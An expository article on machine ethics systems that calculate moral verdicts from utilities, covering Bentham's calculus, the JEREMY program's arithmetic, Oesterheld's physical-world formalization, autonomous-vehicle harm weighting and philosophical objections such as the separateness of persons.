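# Machines that calculate right and wrong from pleasure, harm and other measures of utility

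## The idea of moral arithmetic and the program JEREMY

Machine ethics is the study and building of computer systems that make moral judgements or advise on them. Some of these systems apply rules, such as a ban on deception, some learn from collections of human judgements, and others calculate. A calculating system takes a list of the actions open to someone, assigns a number to each action's effect on each person, and combines the numbers into a verdict. Researchers call such a number a utility. It may stand for pleasure, health, lives or satisfied preferences, depending on the system, and a higher number means a better outcome.

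In *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) describe judgement by consequences as a popular approach, perhaps the most popular, and attribute this to how easily designers can modify it. They also use the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. A cash machine is an implicit agent. It handles money honestly because its programmers made it count correctly, but nothing inside it represents honesty. An explicit agent holds a moral principle in a form that it can apply to new information, much as a chess program holds the board and works out the legal moves. Programs that add up utilities are explicit agents because their code contains the principle as a formula.

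The formula comes from utilitarianism, the best-known of the theories that judge actions by their consequences. The relevant version is hedonistic act utilitarianism, under which the right action is the one likely to give the greatest total of pleasure minus displeasure over everyone affected. It is hedonistic because only pleasure and displeasure count as good or bad in themselves, and it is an "act" theory because it assesses actions one at a time. A rule utilitarian looks instead for the rule that would do the most good if everybody followed it, and the two approaches can disagree. Zhong and colleagues mention stealing food for a starving child, which a general rule against theft forbids but an act utilitarian may allow.

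### Bentham's seven circumstances

The thought that one could work out such a total by arithmetic is much older than computers. Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), the English philosopher and one of the founders of utilitarianism, gave instructions for it in the fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. He had legislators in mind. Pleasures and pains are the instruments a legislator works with, Bentham reasoned, so a legislator had better know what they are worth. In his account the worth of a pleasure or pain depends on seven "circumstances":

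1. Intensity is how strong the feeling is.
2. Duration is how long it lasts.
3. Certainty is how sure it is to happen.
4. Propinquity is how soon it will come.
5. Fecundity is the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow it.
6. Purity is the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not follow it, so an evening's drinking that ends in a hangover is an impure pleasure.
7. Extent is the number of people who feel it.

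Bentham pointed out that fecundity and purity do not quite fit in the list. Strictly speaking, they are properties of the act that causes a feeling, so they matter only when someone is judging the act.

The procedure starts with one person, preferably one whom the act affects most directly. It adds up the values of all the pleasures the act would bring that person, immediate and later, and does the same for the pains. The balance is the act's good or bad tendency for that person. The procedure then repeats these steps for everyone else whose interests are at stake and compares the total of the good balances with the total of the bad ones. If the good total is larger, the act has a good tendency for the community as a whole.

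Bentham did not expect anyone to go through all this before every moral judgement or every vote on a law. He offered it as a standard to keep in view, and thought that people's deliberation would be more exact the closer it came to that standard. The chapter gives no unit for measuring pleasure. Bentham appeals instead to ordinary practice, observing that the value of an estate in land depends on how long the owner will hold it (duration), how certain the owner is to get it (certainty) and how soon (propinquity). He left intensity out of the comparison because how strongly the land will please its owner depends on the use that the particular owner makes of it, which nobody can estimate in advance. This is a problem for anyone who wants to write a program, because the program needs a figure for intensity.

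### The four parts of a calculating system

Bentham's instructions are for judging one act at a time. A program that recommends an action has to compare several, so every such system has the same four parts. The options are the actions being compared. The affected parties are the people or other beings whose gains and losses enter the calculation. The values are one or more numbers for what each option would do to each party. The rule turns the values into a verdict. The utilitarian rule is to pick the option whose values add up to the highest total, though designers have tried other rules.

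Somebody or something has to supply each part. The computer scientist James Gips, in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, a speculative paper for a workshop in 1991, listed what a robot would need in order to do the whole job unaided: a way to describe the current situation, a way to generate possible actions, a means of predicting the situation that each action would bring about, and a method of evaluating that situation. Gips thought prediction extremely difficult. He nevertheless located the "ethical" component of the system in the evaluation alone, and gave it a general form:

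Σ wᵢ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the amount of pleasure, happiness or other good that person i receives, and wᵢ is the weight given to that person. The same formula can express several moral outlooks, which differ only in the weights. An ethical egoist assigns a weight of 1 to himself and 0 to everyone else. An altruist assigns 0 to himself and a positive weight to everyone else. A utilitarian gives everyone the same weight. Gips also mentioned giving extra weight to people who are badly off, to address the complaint that utilitarianism is unjust.

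### How JEREMY works

In 2005, Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen, a team of computer scientists and an ethicist, implemented the equal-weights version in a working program called JEREMY. They explain in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006) that they began with hedonistic act utilitarianism because it was the one theory that plainly tried to make ethics computable, and they cite Bentham's phrase for it, "moral arithmetic". They describe the program in a single paragraph, and a reader could do its calculations by hand.

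The user types in a description of an action and the name of a person whom the action affects. Then come two estimates. One is the amount of pleasure or displeasure that the person would get from the action, which the user picks from five levels: very pleasurable, somewhat pleasurable, neither, somewhat displeasurable, very displeasurable. The other is how likely that feeling is, from three levels: very likely, somewhat likely, not very likely. The user repeats this for every affected person and for every action under consideration. Behind the screen, the five amounts stand for 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the three likelihoods for 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. For each action the program multiplies amount by likelihood for each person and adds up the products:

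total for an action = Σ (amount × likelihood), over all the people it affects

The action with the highest total is the right one. If two or more actions tie for the highest total, the program displays all of them, which the theory treats as equally correct.

Multiplying by likelihood is the usual way of discounting an uncertain outcome. A score of 2 × 0.8 treats the person as having an 80 per cent chance of a pleasure worth 2 and a 20 per cent chance of neither pleasure nor pain. The user has no separate field for the possibility that the action might backfire and make the same person miserable. The scale is also coarse, since a person's product can take only thirteen values, from −1.6 to 1.6. Because "very likely" stands for 0.8, a user cannot enter an outcome as certain.

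Suppose a user has a free evening and must choose between visiting a friend in hospital and going to a concert for which they have a ticket. The visit would very likely please the friend a great deal, and the user is somewhat likely to find it mildly unpleasant. The concert is somewhat likely to give the user great pleasure, but the friend would very likely be a little unhappy.

| Action | Person | Amount | Likelihood | Product |
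|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the friend | Friend | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Visit the friend | Visitor | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Go to the concert | Visitor | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Go to the concert | Friend | −1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The visit totals 1.1 and the concert 0.2, so the program recommends the visit. Changing any one of the eight answers by a single step leaves the visit ahead, but two such changes can reverse the recommendation. If the visit would please the friend only somewhat and the visitor is very likely to love the concert, the visit drops to 0.3 and the concert rises to 0.8.

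Gips's weights show how much the result depends on treating the two people equally. An egoist would count only the visitor's rows and go to the concert, which scores 1.0 against −0.5 for the alternative. The concert would also win if the visitor counted the friend's feelings but weighted his or her own more than 1.6 times as heavily, though JEREMY has no setting for this.

JEREMY keeps three of Bentham's seven circumstances. Intensity becomes the five levels of amount, certainty the three levels of likelihood, and extent the list of people. The program leaves out duration, propinquity, fecundity and purity. A user can allow for these informally, for example by calling a long-lasting pleasure "very" pleasurable or by weighing a party's pleasure against the hangover before choosing a level, but then the user does that part of the sum mentally. JEREMY takes a single net estimate per person and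 action, whereas Bentham set out each person's pleasures and pains separately before balancing them.

Duration is probably the most serious of the four losses. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), a survey of ethical principles for AI, describes a fuller version of the calculation, which it credits to Anderson and co-workers, that multiplies intensity, duration and probability for each person. Including duration can reverse a verdict. Suppose the hospital visit takes three dull hours but cheers the friend for only one, while the concert gives three hours of enjoyment and the friend's disappointment passes within the hour. With the same intensities and likelihoods as in the table, the visit now scores 1.6 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.1, and the concert scores higher, at 1.0 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 2.2.

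### Can a machine follow the theory as well as a person can?

Anderson and colleagues drew a conclusion from JEREMY that reaches well beyond evenings out. Machines, they held, can follow hedonistic act utilitarianism at least as well as human beings can, and perhaps better. Their argument is short and runs roughly as follows:

1. To follow the theory is to consider the possible actions, estimate the pleasure and displeasure each would bring to everyone affected, and choose the action with the greatest net total.
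2. People tend to estimate the total loosely, whereas a machine can do the arithmetic strictly.
3. A designer can program a machine to be impartial.
4. A designer can program a machine to consider all the possible actions.
5. So, given the same data that a human being would need, a machine can follow the theory at least as well as a human being.

The authors make these claims about an ideal version of a system such as JEREMY, and some premises depend more than others on the system being ideal.

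A computer adds better than a person does, but the gain may be small in practice when the figures going in are rough guesses on a five-point scale. Exact addition prevents arithmetic mistakes but doesn't correct errors in the guesses.

JEREMY's formula is impartial, since it gives each person's product the same weight in the sum, but the user's estimates may not be. The user who wants to hear the concert also decides whether the friend would be "very" or only "somewhat" pleased by a visit, and the program cannot detect a biased estimate. It seems plausible that people notice self-serving estimates more easily when they have to write one down for each person, but the program's existence does not show that they do.

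JEREMY is furthest from meeting the premise about considering every action, because it compares only the actions that the user enters. If the user doesn't think of visiting the friend in the afternoon and going to the concert at night, JEREMY calculates no total for that option. An ideal version would need a way of generating possible actions, which is the second item on Gips's list. It would also need a way of predicting the effects of each action, which is the hard part.

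Gips also suggested that a robot might be able to live entirely by utilitarianism, which few people could do. Anyone who took the theory that seriously would have to ask at every moment what would do most for the general well-being, and would find that the price of a restaurant dinner could feed starving children and the price of a cinema ticket could help to inoculate newborns. But Gips wondered whether we would like the consequences of a robot living this way.

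The conclusion includes the condition "given the same data", so it compares a machine with a person who has the same information. A person applying the theory needs to know how much pleasure a hospital visit will give, just as a machine does, so lacking that knowledge is no special handicap for machines. Anderson and Anderson (2011) repeat the point in *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics*, writing that we would probably need some scale for the intensity and duration of each person's pleasure, and that a human being would need that information too.

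Comparing human and machine "given the same data" is consistent with the theory, since no utilitarian, human or machine, can calculate without data. But the condition leaves out most of the work, which is judging what the data are. In JEREMY's case a person does this, drawing on years of knowing the friend, the friend's voice over the telephone and some memory of what it is like to lie in a hospital ward. The program receives the result as two menu choices, and it could not begin to apply the theory unless someone filled in the form. The comparison therefore covers only the final multiplying and adding, which machines could always be expected to do well.

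Such data may also not exist in the form the formula needs. Gips called this "a tremendous problem of measurement" and doubted that anyone could predict individuals' pleasure or well-being in a way that could be added up, or even compared between people. The fact that humans face the same problem doesn't solve it, because if the numbers have no shared meaning, neither a human nor a machine can meaningfully add them.

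*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a philosophical reply to the Andersons' work, presents a more favorable view of using numbers. It gives the example of a doctor who asks a patient to rate a pain from 1 to 10. The question is irritating and at first seems unanswerable, but with a little urging most patients settle on a number or a range, such as "between 4 and 6". Perhaps people resist putting numbers on moral goods only because they are unused to it. The example shows that people can put numbers on feelings, but it supports JEREMY less than it seems to, because the patient is reporting their own present pain, while JEREMY's user has to predict someone else's future feelings.

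### Four criteria, and the one the theory fails

Even if a machine could follow hedonistic act utilitarianism perfectly, it might not be a good theory to follow. Anderson and colleagues proposed four criteria for a theory meant to guide action. It should be consistent, never making the same action in the same circumstances both right and wrong. It should be complete, giving an answer in any ethical dilemma. It should be practical, so that people can follow it. And it should agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists about which actions are required and which are forbidden.

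JEREMY's designers judge the theory to be consistent, complete and capable of being made practical. A single total secures consistency and completeness because each action gets one number, so no action can be both best and not best, and any list of numbers has a highest member or a tie for highest. But two honest users may give different estimates for the same dilemma and get opposite verdicts, even though the program is consistent both times. JEREMY itself is the evidence that the theory can be made practical, though its designers acknowledge that they simplified the input requirements to build it.

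The theory conflicts with intuition. Most ethicists, the authors report, believe that it can permit violating an individual's rights whenever doing so is likely to produce the best net result. In their example, the theory permits killing one person to save five, but intuitively, it is wrong to kill one person to save several. JEREMY's scale produces the same conflict. If the user scores survival as very pleasurable and death as very displeasurable, and rates each outcome as very likely, killing the one person totals 6.4 and holding back totals −6.4. In the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill tried to show that considerations of justice fall under the utilitarian principle. The authors call this attempt heroic but add that ethicists have generally not accepted it.

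*Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* raises a less violent version of the same worry, in which one person or group is humiliated for everyone else's amusement. In JEREMY, the victim's misery can never count for more than −1.6, however cruel the joke, while an onlooker who is somewhat likely to be somewhat amused contributes 0.5. Only four such onlookers are needed to bring the total to 0.4, so the humiliation scores higher than doing nothing. Part of the problem is the program's scale, which stops at −2 and so cannot register extreme suffering. A longer scale would raise the number of onlookers needed, but under the theory some number would always be enough to justify the humiliation.

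Some utilitarians would answer that the fourth criterion is at fault. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* appeals to the moral philosopher R. M. Hare, who distinguished two levels of moral thinking. In daily life people are short of time and information, so they do best to rely on rules of thumb, the familiar rights and duties, which have evolved because they usually lead to good results. At the critical level, with full information and time to reason impartially, the right action is whatever has the best consequences, even if it offends a moral intuition. On this view, our horror at killing one person to save five is a sound habit at the everyday level, but it gives little evidence of what would be right under ideal conditions.

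How far this defence succeeds depends on the role one gives to intuitions. Anderson and colleagues treat the settled intuitions of ethicists much like observations, so a theory that conflicts with them has to be revised. Hare's followers trust intuitions within a certain range of cases and doubt them outside it. Running JEREMY can't settle the disagreement, because both sides agree about what the program would output. But the two-level view has an uncomfortable implication for machines. Real systems work with rough data and limited time, so by Hare's reasoning they belong on the everyday level and should follow rules. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* accepts this, proposing that an artificial agent should start with the ordinary duties and only eventually reason as a utilitarian.

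The builders of JEREMY moved from a single total to weighing several duties against one another in their next system, W.D. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes W.D. as a response to the critics of act utilitarianism. The builders still consider intensity, duration and the number of people affected, three of the seven circumstances on Bentham's list, when they estimate how far an action satisfies or violates a duty.

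## Who is counted and how a person appears in the calculation

JEREMY counted only the friend and the visitor when it evaluated the hospital visit, because the user typed in only those two names. Suppose the hospital is so far away that the visitor would get home too late to work an early shift the next morning. A colleague would have to cover the shift and would very likely be very unhappy about it, which JEREMY scores as −2 × 0.8 = −1.6. Adding the colleague lowers the total for visiting from 1.1 to −0.5. The total for the concert stays at 0.2, so JEREMY now selects the concert as the right action.

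In a sum, leaving a person out has the same effect as giving them a score of zero. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) sets out minimum conditions for any method of combining moral values. One of them, neutrality, requires that adding a morally neutral value leave the result unchanged. Addition meets this condition, but averaging doesn't, because each extra zero pulls the average towards zero. The condition is sensible, but it also means that the total doesn't show whether a colleague was indifferent or the system's user forgot to mention them.

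Whether leaving someone out matters depends on the margin between the options. The visit led by 0.9, so adding one forgotten person would reverse the verdict only if the visit were at least somewhat likely to make them very unhappy. Adding two forgotten people would also reverse it if the visit were somewhat likely to make each of them somewhat unhappy, since each would contribute −0.5. The user can safely leave out anyone whom both options affect equally, because that person would add the same amount to both totals.

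### Names, head counts and types

JEREMY lists each person by name in a separate row for each action, so a reader can see who gains and who loses, and a designer could attach a weight to each person. But it stores only people's names and scores, so it has no record that the friend is ill. If the user swapped the names on two rows and left the numbers alone, the total would be the same. Baum and Slavkovik call this property anonymity. They find it attractive when the values belong to different people, but do not make it a minimum condition, because how compelling it is depends on what the values represent.

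Another way to represent people is to attach a head count to a consequence. The program HERA has no explicit people in its models, but Zhong and colleagues report that its utilities in life-and-death dilemmas reflect the number of deaths. This records the size of the loss, which is the most important fact in many dilemmas, but not who bears it. If two injuries count as −2, the figure is the same whether two people suffer one injury each or one person suffers both. A designer who later wants to give extra weight to the worst-off person would first have to add individuals to the model.

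A system can also describe people by type. The Moral Machine, an online survey that gathered more than 40 million decisions about crashes involving autonomous vehicles, varied nine factors, including whether the potential victims were young or elderly, passengers or pedestrians, humans or pets. Other researchers have since estimated weights from the answers. A system that uses types treats everyone who shares the features its designer chose as interchangeable. If those features do not include wearing a helmet, it counts motorcyclists with and without helmets alike.

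### Finding the people in a physical world

When people are represented by name, head count or type, somebody has to specify in advance who is affected. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to do without this step. Preference utilitarianism is the theory that the best outcome is the one that most satisfies preferences, whether or not it brings pleasure. Earlier mathematical versions start with a set of agents, each with a known utility function. But matter in the physical world isn't labeled as agent or non-agent, so a complete theory has to specify which objects have preferences and what those preferences are.

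Oesterheld's model world is a cellular automaton, a set of cells that are each in one of a finite number of states, with a fixed rule that determines the arrangement of states at each time step from the one before. A structure is any pattern on a finite set of cells, whether it behaves like an organism or is a patch of background. A history is the whole sequence of arrangements, and a utility function assigns a number to every possible history.

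To work out what a structure wants, Oesterheld treats each utility function as a hypothesis about the aim of an imaginary chooser who selected the structure. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of the aim u, given the structure s:

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

P(u) is how plausible the aim is in itself, and Oesterheld suggests higher values for simpler aims. P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser with that aim would pick s at that time step. P(s) is the overall probability of s across all possible aims.

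In a made-up case, there are two possible aims: the survival of a certain pattern, with a prior probability of 0.2, and indifference, with a prior probability of 0.8. An indifferent chooser picks each of 100 available structures with probability 0.01. If only ten of them keep the pattern alive, a chooser who wants survival picks each of those ten with probability 0.1. The probability that one of these ten structures "wants" survival is then 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.008), or about 0.71. If fifty structures would keep the pattern alive equally well, the probability drops to 0.33. Bringing about something that would probably have happened anyway is weak evidence of wanting it. Oesterheld gives the example of entropy, a measure of disorder. Entropy increases almost everywhere, so we do not say that an object prefers it to increase.

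The welfare of a structure is the average of all the utility functions, weighted by these probabilities:

welfare of s in history h = Σ P(u | s) × u(h), over all utility functions u

Oesterheld then adds up the welfare of every structure at every time step. Patches of background should not affect the comparison between histories, because their most probable utility functions are constant and give every history the same value.

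In this representation, the calculation has access to an agent's entire physical make-up, so a user can't leave someone out by forgetting to enter their name. But a person is no longer a single unit in the calculation. The sum has a term for every finite set of cells at every time step, so a creature that lasts a thousand steps appears in at least a thousand terms, and there are separate terms for the creature together with part of its surroundings. Oesterheld's formula has no explicit weights like those in Gips's, but its probabilities partly act as weights. In the example, a structure with a probability of 0.33 adds less than half as much to the case for survival as one with 0.71.

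Nobody can run this calculation, because the prior Oesterheld suggests is incomputable and applying the method to the real world would take information about every particle. The infinite sums may also fail to converge, though one can sometimes still rank two histories by adding up the differences between them. Oesterheld also worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total, which is hard to check because the total is incomputable.

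### Animals and people who do not exist yet

JEREMY's form requires the name of a person, but the arithmetic would work just as well for a dog. Oesterheld cut from the paper a discussion of which beings matter and published it on the website Reducing Suffering. In it, Oesterheld argues against any cut-off, such as consciousness or personhood, because nobody has defined these terms rigorously and a threshold gives very different standing to two nearly identical creatures on either side of it. Oesterheld prefers a continuous scale, on which humans have stronger preferences than mice, mice have stronger preferences than bacteria, and even inanimate objects have a place at the bottom. A scale avoids the sudden jump, but small weights add up. If a bacterium counted for a billionth of a human, ten billion bacteria would count for ten people.

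In *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*, Grau (2010) holds that the important difference is whether a creature has a strong individual identity. Grau considers a position, discussed by the philosopher Robert Nozick, that people may sacrifice an animal if the total benefit to other people or animals is greater than the loss, but may not use a human being in this way. Grau thinks something close to this is reasonable for animals, and for any future robots that can feel but lack a sense of self. A program built on this view would need to sum benefits and losses for animals and apply a separate constraint to protect people. Grau notes that Nozick did not finally accept the position, and that the philosopher Frances Kamm has argued that it is wrong to make one animal suffer greatly to spare many others a slight pain.

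Future people are hard to list by name, although a head count can include them if somebody predicts how many there will be. Oesterheld's sum includes them automatically because it covers all time steps, so it must also put a value on bringing new creatures into existence. That value depends on the constant utility functions, because every patch of cells contributes a term in every history. If a creature comes to exist where there would otherwise be background, its welfare replaces the background's constant value, and that constant determines how satisfied the creature must be for its existence to raise the total. Oesterheld calls constant functions irrelevant to decisions, but this seems to hold only when the same patches are indifferent in both histories.

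A similar issue arises for proposed AI systems that would follow society's combined ethical views. Seth Baum (2020) calls the question of whose views to include "standing". *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a Global Catastrophic Risk Institute summary of Baum's later work, mentions that people could manipulate the outcome by changing who makes up society, through fertility policy or even genocide. Baum writes about whose opinions count, but a welfare total can be manipulated in the same way if it covers only the people who end up existing.

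### Classes of road user

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) describes ethical valence theory, which an automated vehicle can use to choose what to do when every available action would endanger somebody or break a traffic rule. Each road user has a claim not to be harmed, which is stronger the worse the injury would be. Each also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to protect that type of person. The designers choose a moral profile, which determines how the vehicle resolves conflicts between its passengers and everyone else.

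The authors' example has six classes. From highest to lowest they are young pedestrians, old pedestrians, young vehicle passengers, old vehicle passengers, adult pedestrians and adult vehicle passengers. The order follows studies suggesting that western societies prefer to spare the young and the vulnerable. For groups, the one with more members in high classes ranks higher. The procedure then runs as follows:

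1. For each possible collision, calculate how abruptly each party's speed would change, and multiply this by a factor for the party's vulnerability. The product is the harm.
2. Average the harm over what might actually happen. In the example an action usually has a 0.8 chance of going as planned and a 0.1 chance of ending in each of two neighbouring outcomes.
3. Check whether the change of speed is above a threshold for severe injury, such as 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian or 7.78 for a frontal crash between vehicles.
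4. Apply the moral profile. "Risk-averse altruism" minimises expected harm to the road user with the highest valence, provided that the risk to the vehicle's own passengers is not severe. If it is severe whatever the vehicle does, the profile protects the passengers. "Threshold egoism" protects the passengers unless the risk to someone of higher valence is severe.

In the worked example, the vehicle carries one young passenger and two adults. It can hit a wall, a young pedestrian, or a car carrying one young and one old passenger. The pedestrian has the highest valence and the vehicle's own passengers have the lowest.

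| Speed | Vehicle hits | Expected harm to own passengers | Expected harm to other car | Expected harm to pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | Other car | 7.02 | 15.12 | 1.57 |
| 15 m/s | Pedestrian | 2.46 | 1.68 | 12.57 |
| 15 m/s | Wall | 12.64 | 0 | 1.57 |
| 7.5 m/s | Other car | 4.08 | 9.76 | 0.56 |
| 7.5 m/s | Pedestrian | 1.12 | 1.08 | 4.51 |
| 7.5 m/s | Wall | 4.86 | 0 | 0.56 |

At 15 metres per second every collision is severe, so the altruistic profile falls back on protecting the passengers and runs over the pedestrian, while the egoistic profile drives into the wall. At half that speed, hitting the pedestrian or the wall is no longer severe, and the two profiles swap choices. A buyer who chose "altruism" to protect children would probably not expect the car to run over the pedestrian at the higher speed.

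The procedure gives each vehicle a single harm figure, so three people in a vehicle add no more to the expected harm than one would. The number of passengers and their ages affect only the vehicle's rank.

One rule in the team's later paper, *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023), multiplies each party's expected harm by a weight based on valence and picks the action with the lowest total. If every weight is 1, the figures for 15 metres per second add up to 23.71 for hitting the other car, 16.71 for the pedestrian and 14.21 for the wall, so the vehicle hits the wall. If the weight for its own passengers is more than about 1.25 times the weight for everyone else, it hits the pedestrian. The paper suggests setting the weights by listing standard cases with the desired results and searching for weights that produce them. Weights found this way can extend people's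 judgements to new cases, but they cannot justify those judgements.

### Equal and unequal weights

The argument for equal weights is that nobody should count for less because of who they are. Equal weights also mean designers don't have to rank people, which removes one opportunity for prejudice. Evans and colleagues report that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving similarly ruled out any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. The six classes in their example would violate this rule, though a plain distinction between pedestrians and passengers might not.

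Some choices that seem to require weighting people unequally can be justified by a better estimate of the effects. In the film *I, Robot*, which Grau discusses, a robot saves a man with a 45 per cent chance of survival and leaves a girl with an 11 per cent chance. If only the chances of survival matter and both lives count equally, the robot is right, and the girl's life would have to count more than four times as much to change the answer. But Grau points out that a utilitarian might favour the girl without giving her extra weight, since she probably has more years ahead of her and more people who would grieve.

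Weighting by role has a different basis. People expect a car they own or hire to protect them and their families, and Evans and colleagues suggest that this is partly because they see the car as acting on their behalf. Ordinary morality allows some partiality. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger, and said that looking for an impartial justification for saving his wife would be "one thought too many". Grau replies that a robot need not have such attachments unless somebody builds them in. A defender of the passenger could say that the attachment is the passenger's own and the car only acts on it. That seems to explain why passengers want priority, but it gives pedestrians, who never agreed to the arrangement, little reason to accept it.

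The harm figure in ethical valence theory already includes vulnerability, such as a pedestrian's lack of bodywork or an airbag, so giving vulnerable people extra weight through a higher valence counts the same fact twice. Age causes the same confusion. Old people are more likely to be injured in a crash, which strengthens their claim, and a society may also value them more or less than the young, which affects their valence. Evans and colleagues advise designers to be clear about which of these facts they mean.

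Responsibility is even harder to account for. Evans and colleagues take an example from the engineer Noah Goodall, in which a vehicle must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one is wearing a helmet. Hitting the rider with the helmet does less harm but makes it riskier to wear one. Hitting the other rider seems to punish people for breaking the law. The 2023 version of the theory includes a simpler rule that the vehicle may not endanger people who had no part in creating the situation. For example, it may never swerve on to the pavement. This rules out some options before any weighing begins, so nobody has to put a number on blame.

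### The separateness of persons

Some critics object to adding different people's gains and losses at all, however they are weighted. *Separateness of Persons*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, introduces the objection with a visit to the dentist. It makes sense to put up with the drill because the same person avoids worse pain later. Utilitarians reason in the same way about different people, accepting a loss to one for a larger gain to another, although the person who loses gets nothing in return. John Rawls made the objection famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in a passage that Grau quotes: "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons."

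JEREMY's arithmetic illustrates Rawls's point. The original total for visiting was 1.1, the friend's 1.6 minus the visitor's 0.5. The total would have been the same if one person had received both the pleasure and the displeasure. The program keeps separate rows for the two people, but it chooses the action using only the sum.

In Grau's example of killing one person to save five, a doctor takes the organs of a lonely, unhappy patient. Williams's worry about partiality concerned the agent, so a designer could avoid it by building a robot without personal attachments. The objection about the separateness of persons still applies to such a robot, because the people affected by its actions are separate whatever the robot is like. Grau concludes that robots should not treat human beings as a utilitarian would.

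Utilitarians have two main replies. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, from the same textbook, disputes that utilitarians must start with one person's choices and then treat society as one person, since many arguments for the theory do not take that form. This addresses Rawls's account of how people come to be utilitarians, but the theory still allows one person's gain to make up for another's loss.

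Chappell gives the other reply in *Value Receptacles*, agreeing that the objection defeats crude versions of the theory. If total well-being is the only thing of value, people matter only as containers for it. Chappell instead proposes "token-pluralistic" utilitarianism, in which each person's well-being is a separate good. *Separate people have independent value*, a forum post about the same idea, contrasts lives with banknotes. Nobody minds whether they have a twenty-dollar bill or two tens, but someone choosing which of two people to save should feel torn, even if the two lives are equally valuable. So we can weigh lives against each other without treating them as interchangeable.

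Chappell's theory in *Acts, Attitudes, and the Separateness of Persons* (2018) can give exactly the same verdicts as ordinary utilitarianism, differing only in the attitude it recommends towards the losses. The paper quotes the philosopher Seth Lazar's reply that the objection was always about what we ought to do, not about attitudes. For a calculating program, Lazar's point seems decisive. A person can save the five and grieve for the one, but a version of JEREMY that followed Chappell's theory would recommend the same actions as before. At most, a designer could have the program show each person's loss next to the verdict.

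A designer who accepts the objection has to build a machine that decides without adding up claims. Baum and Slavkovik note that some philosophers, most famously John Taurek in 1977, have questioned whether moral decisions require adding values at all. The 2020 version of ethical valence theory rules out, on principle, adding claims together, and its altruistic profile handles claimants one at a time. In the low-speed case, a vehicle with this profile would steer into the wall to spare the pedestrian whether it carried three adults or thirty, as long as the impact stayed below the threshold. Anyone who thinks thirty injured passengers should count for more than three has to add up their claims somehow.

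## What is measured: pleasure, harm, health, lives or preferences

JEREMY adds up how people will feel, while ethical valence theory compares how badly a collision would injure them. Both use numbers, but the choice of what to measure can determine what a system recommends.

Suppose a program has to decide whether a hospital should give a new drug to 100 patients with a painful skin disease. The drug cures 90 of them, but it doesn't help the skin of the other 10 and permanently damages their kidneys. Without the drug, all 100 stay ill. Nobody dies either way. Forty of the patients want the drug, and 60 would rather stay ill than take the risk. With invented scores, the options compare as follows.

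| Quantity | Score for each patient | Drug | No drug | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Cured 1, ill −1, injured −2 | 70 | −100 | Drug |
| Preferences | 1 for getting the option they want, otherwise 0 | 40 | 60 | No drug |
| Health | Cured 950, ill 900, injured 300 | 88,500 | 90,000 | No drug |
| Lives | −1 for each death | 0 | 0 | Tie |

The health scores describe vital signs and the state of the organs, which this disease barely affects, however painful it is. If one of the injured patients died, the options would no longer tie on lives, and a program that counts only deaths would withhold the drug, however many people it cured.

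The hospital could also let each patient choose, which would satisfy all 100 preferences. But if only 40 patients take the drug, it cures about 36 and injures 4, and the pleasure total is −32. A program that measures pleasure would therefore give the drug to everyone, including the 60 who don't want it, unless overruling them reduced each one's pleasure by at least 1.7 points.

### Pleasure and the experience machine

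Pleasure, for a hedonist, is how good an experience feels to the person who has it. Robert Nozick raised the best-known objection to measuring only pleasure in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that stimulates people's brains to give them any experiences they like. They would feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend while they floated in a tank. Nozick thought we would have good reason not to plug in for life, because we want to do things and to be a certain kind of person, and the machine provides only the feeling of it. If he is right, something other than feelings matters, and JEREMY's calculation leaves it out. Plugging in the friend from the hospital would very likely be very pleasurable for the friend, so it would get the maximum score of 1.6.

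Hedonists reply that people may refuse for other reasons, such as fear that the machine will break down or attachment to the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested the second explanation in 2010 by asking students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and could leave. When the story gave no details of their real lives, nearly half chose to stay. Hedonists also point out that people can want something, such as contact with reality, without being better off for having it.

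These replies weaken the objection, though about half of De Brigard's students still chose a reality they knew nothing about. The replies also concern only what is good for the person in the tank. Even if the hedonist is right about that, a program that maximises pleasure would have a reason to plug people in against their will, much as it would give the drug to the 60 unwilling patients.

Majot and Yampolskiy (2014), in *AI safety engineering through introduction of self-reference into felicific calculus*, consider felicific calculus, the usual name for Bentham's arithmetic, as a possible ethical system for artificial agents. To make the calculations easier, they propose giving the machine synthetic pain, pleasure and empathy. Artificial pain would give the machine information about its own condition, so it would still need a way to infer human feelings, which is presumably the purpose of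 the empathy. The proposal also makes it harder to decide whose pleasure should count. If the machine's pleasure is included in the total, a designer could raise the total by increasing that pleasure, without helping anyone else.

### Mistaken and adapted preferences

Measuring preferences, as Oesterheld's formula does, deals neatly with the experience machine, since someone who wants real friends doesn't get them in the tank.

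But people can want something because they have the facts wrong. Suppose 25 of the 60 patients who refuse the drug misread the risk of kidney damage as one in two, and would want the drug if they knew it was one in ten. Correcting their mistake reverses the verdict, with 65 for the drug and 35 against. Many preference utilitarians therefore count only informed preferences, the ones people would have if they knew the relevant facts. The program then has to rely on predictions of preferences that nobody has expressed.

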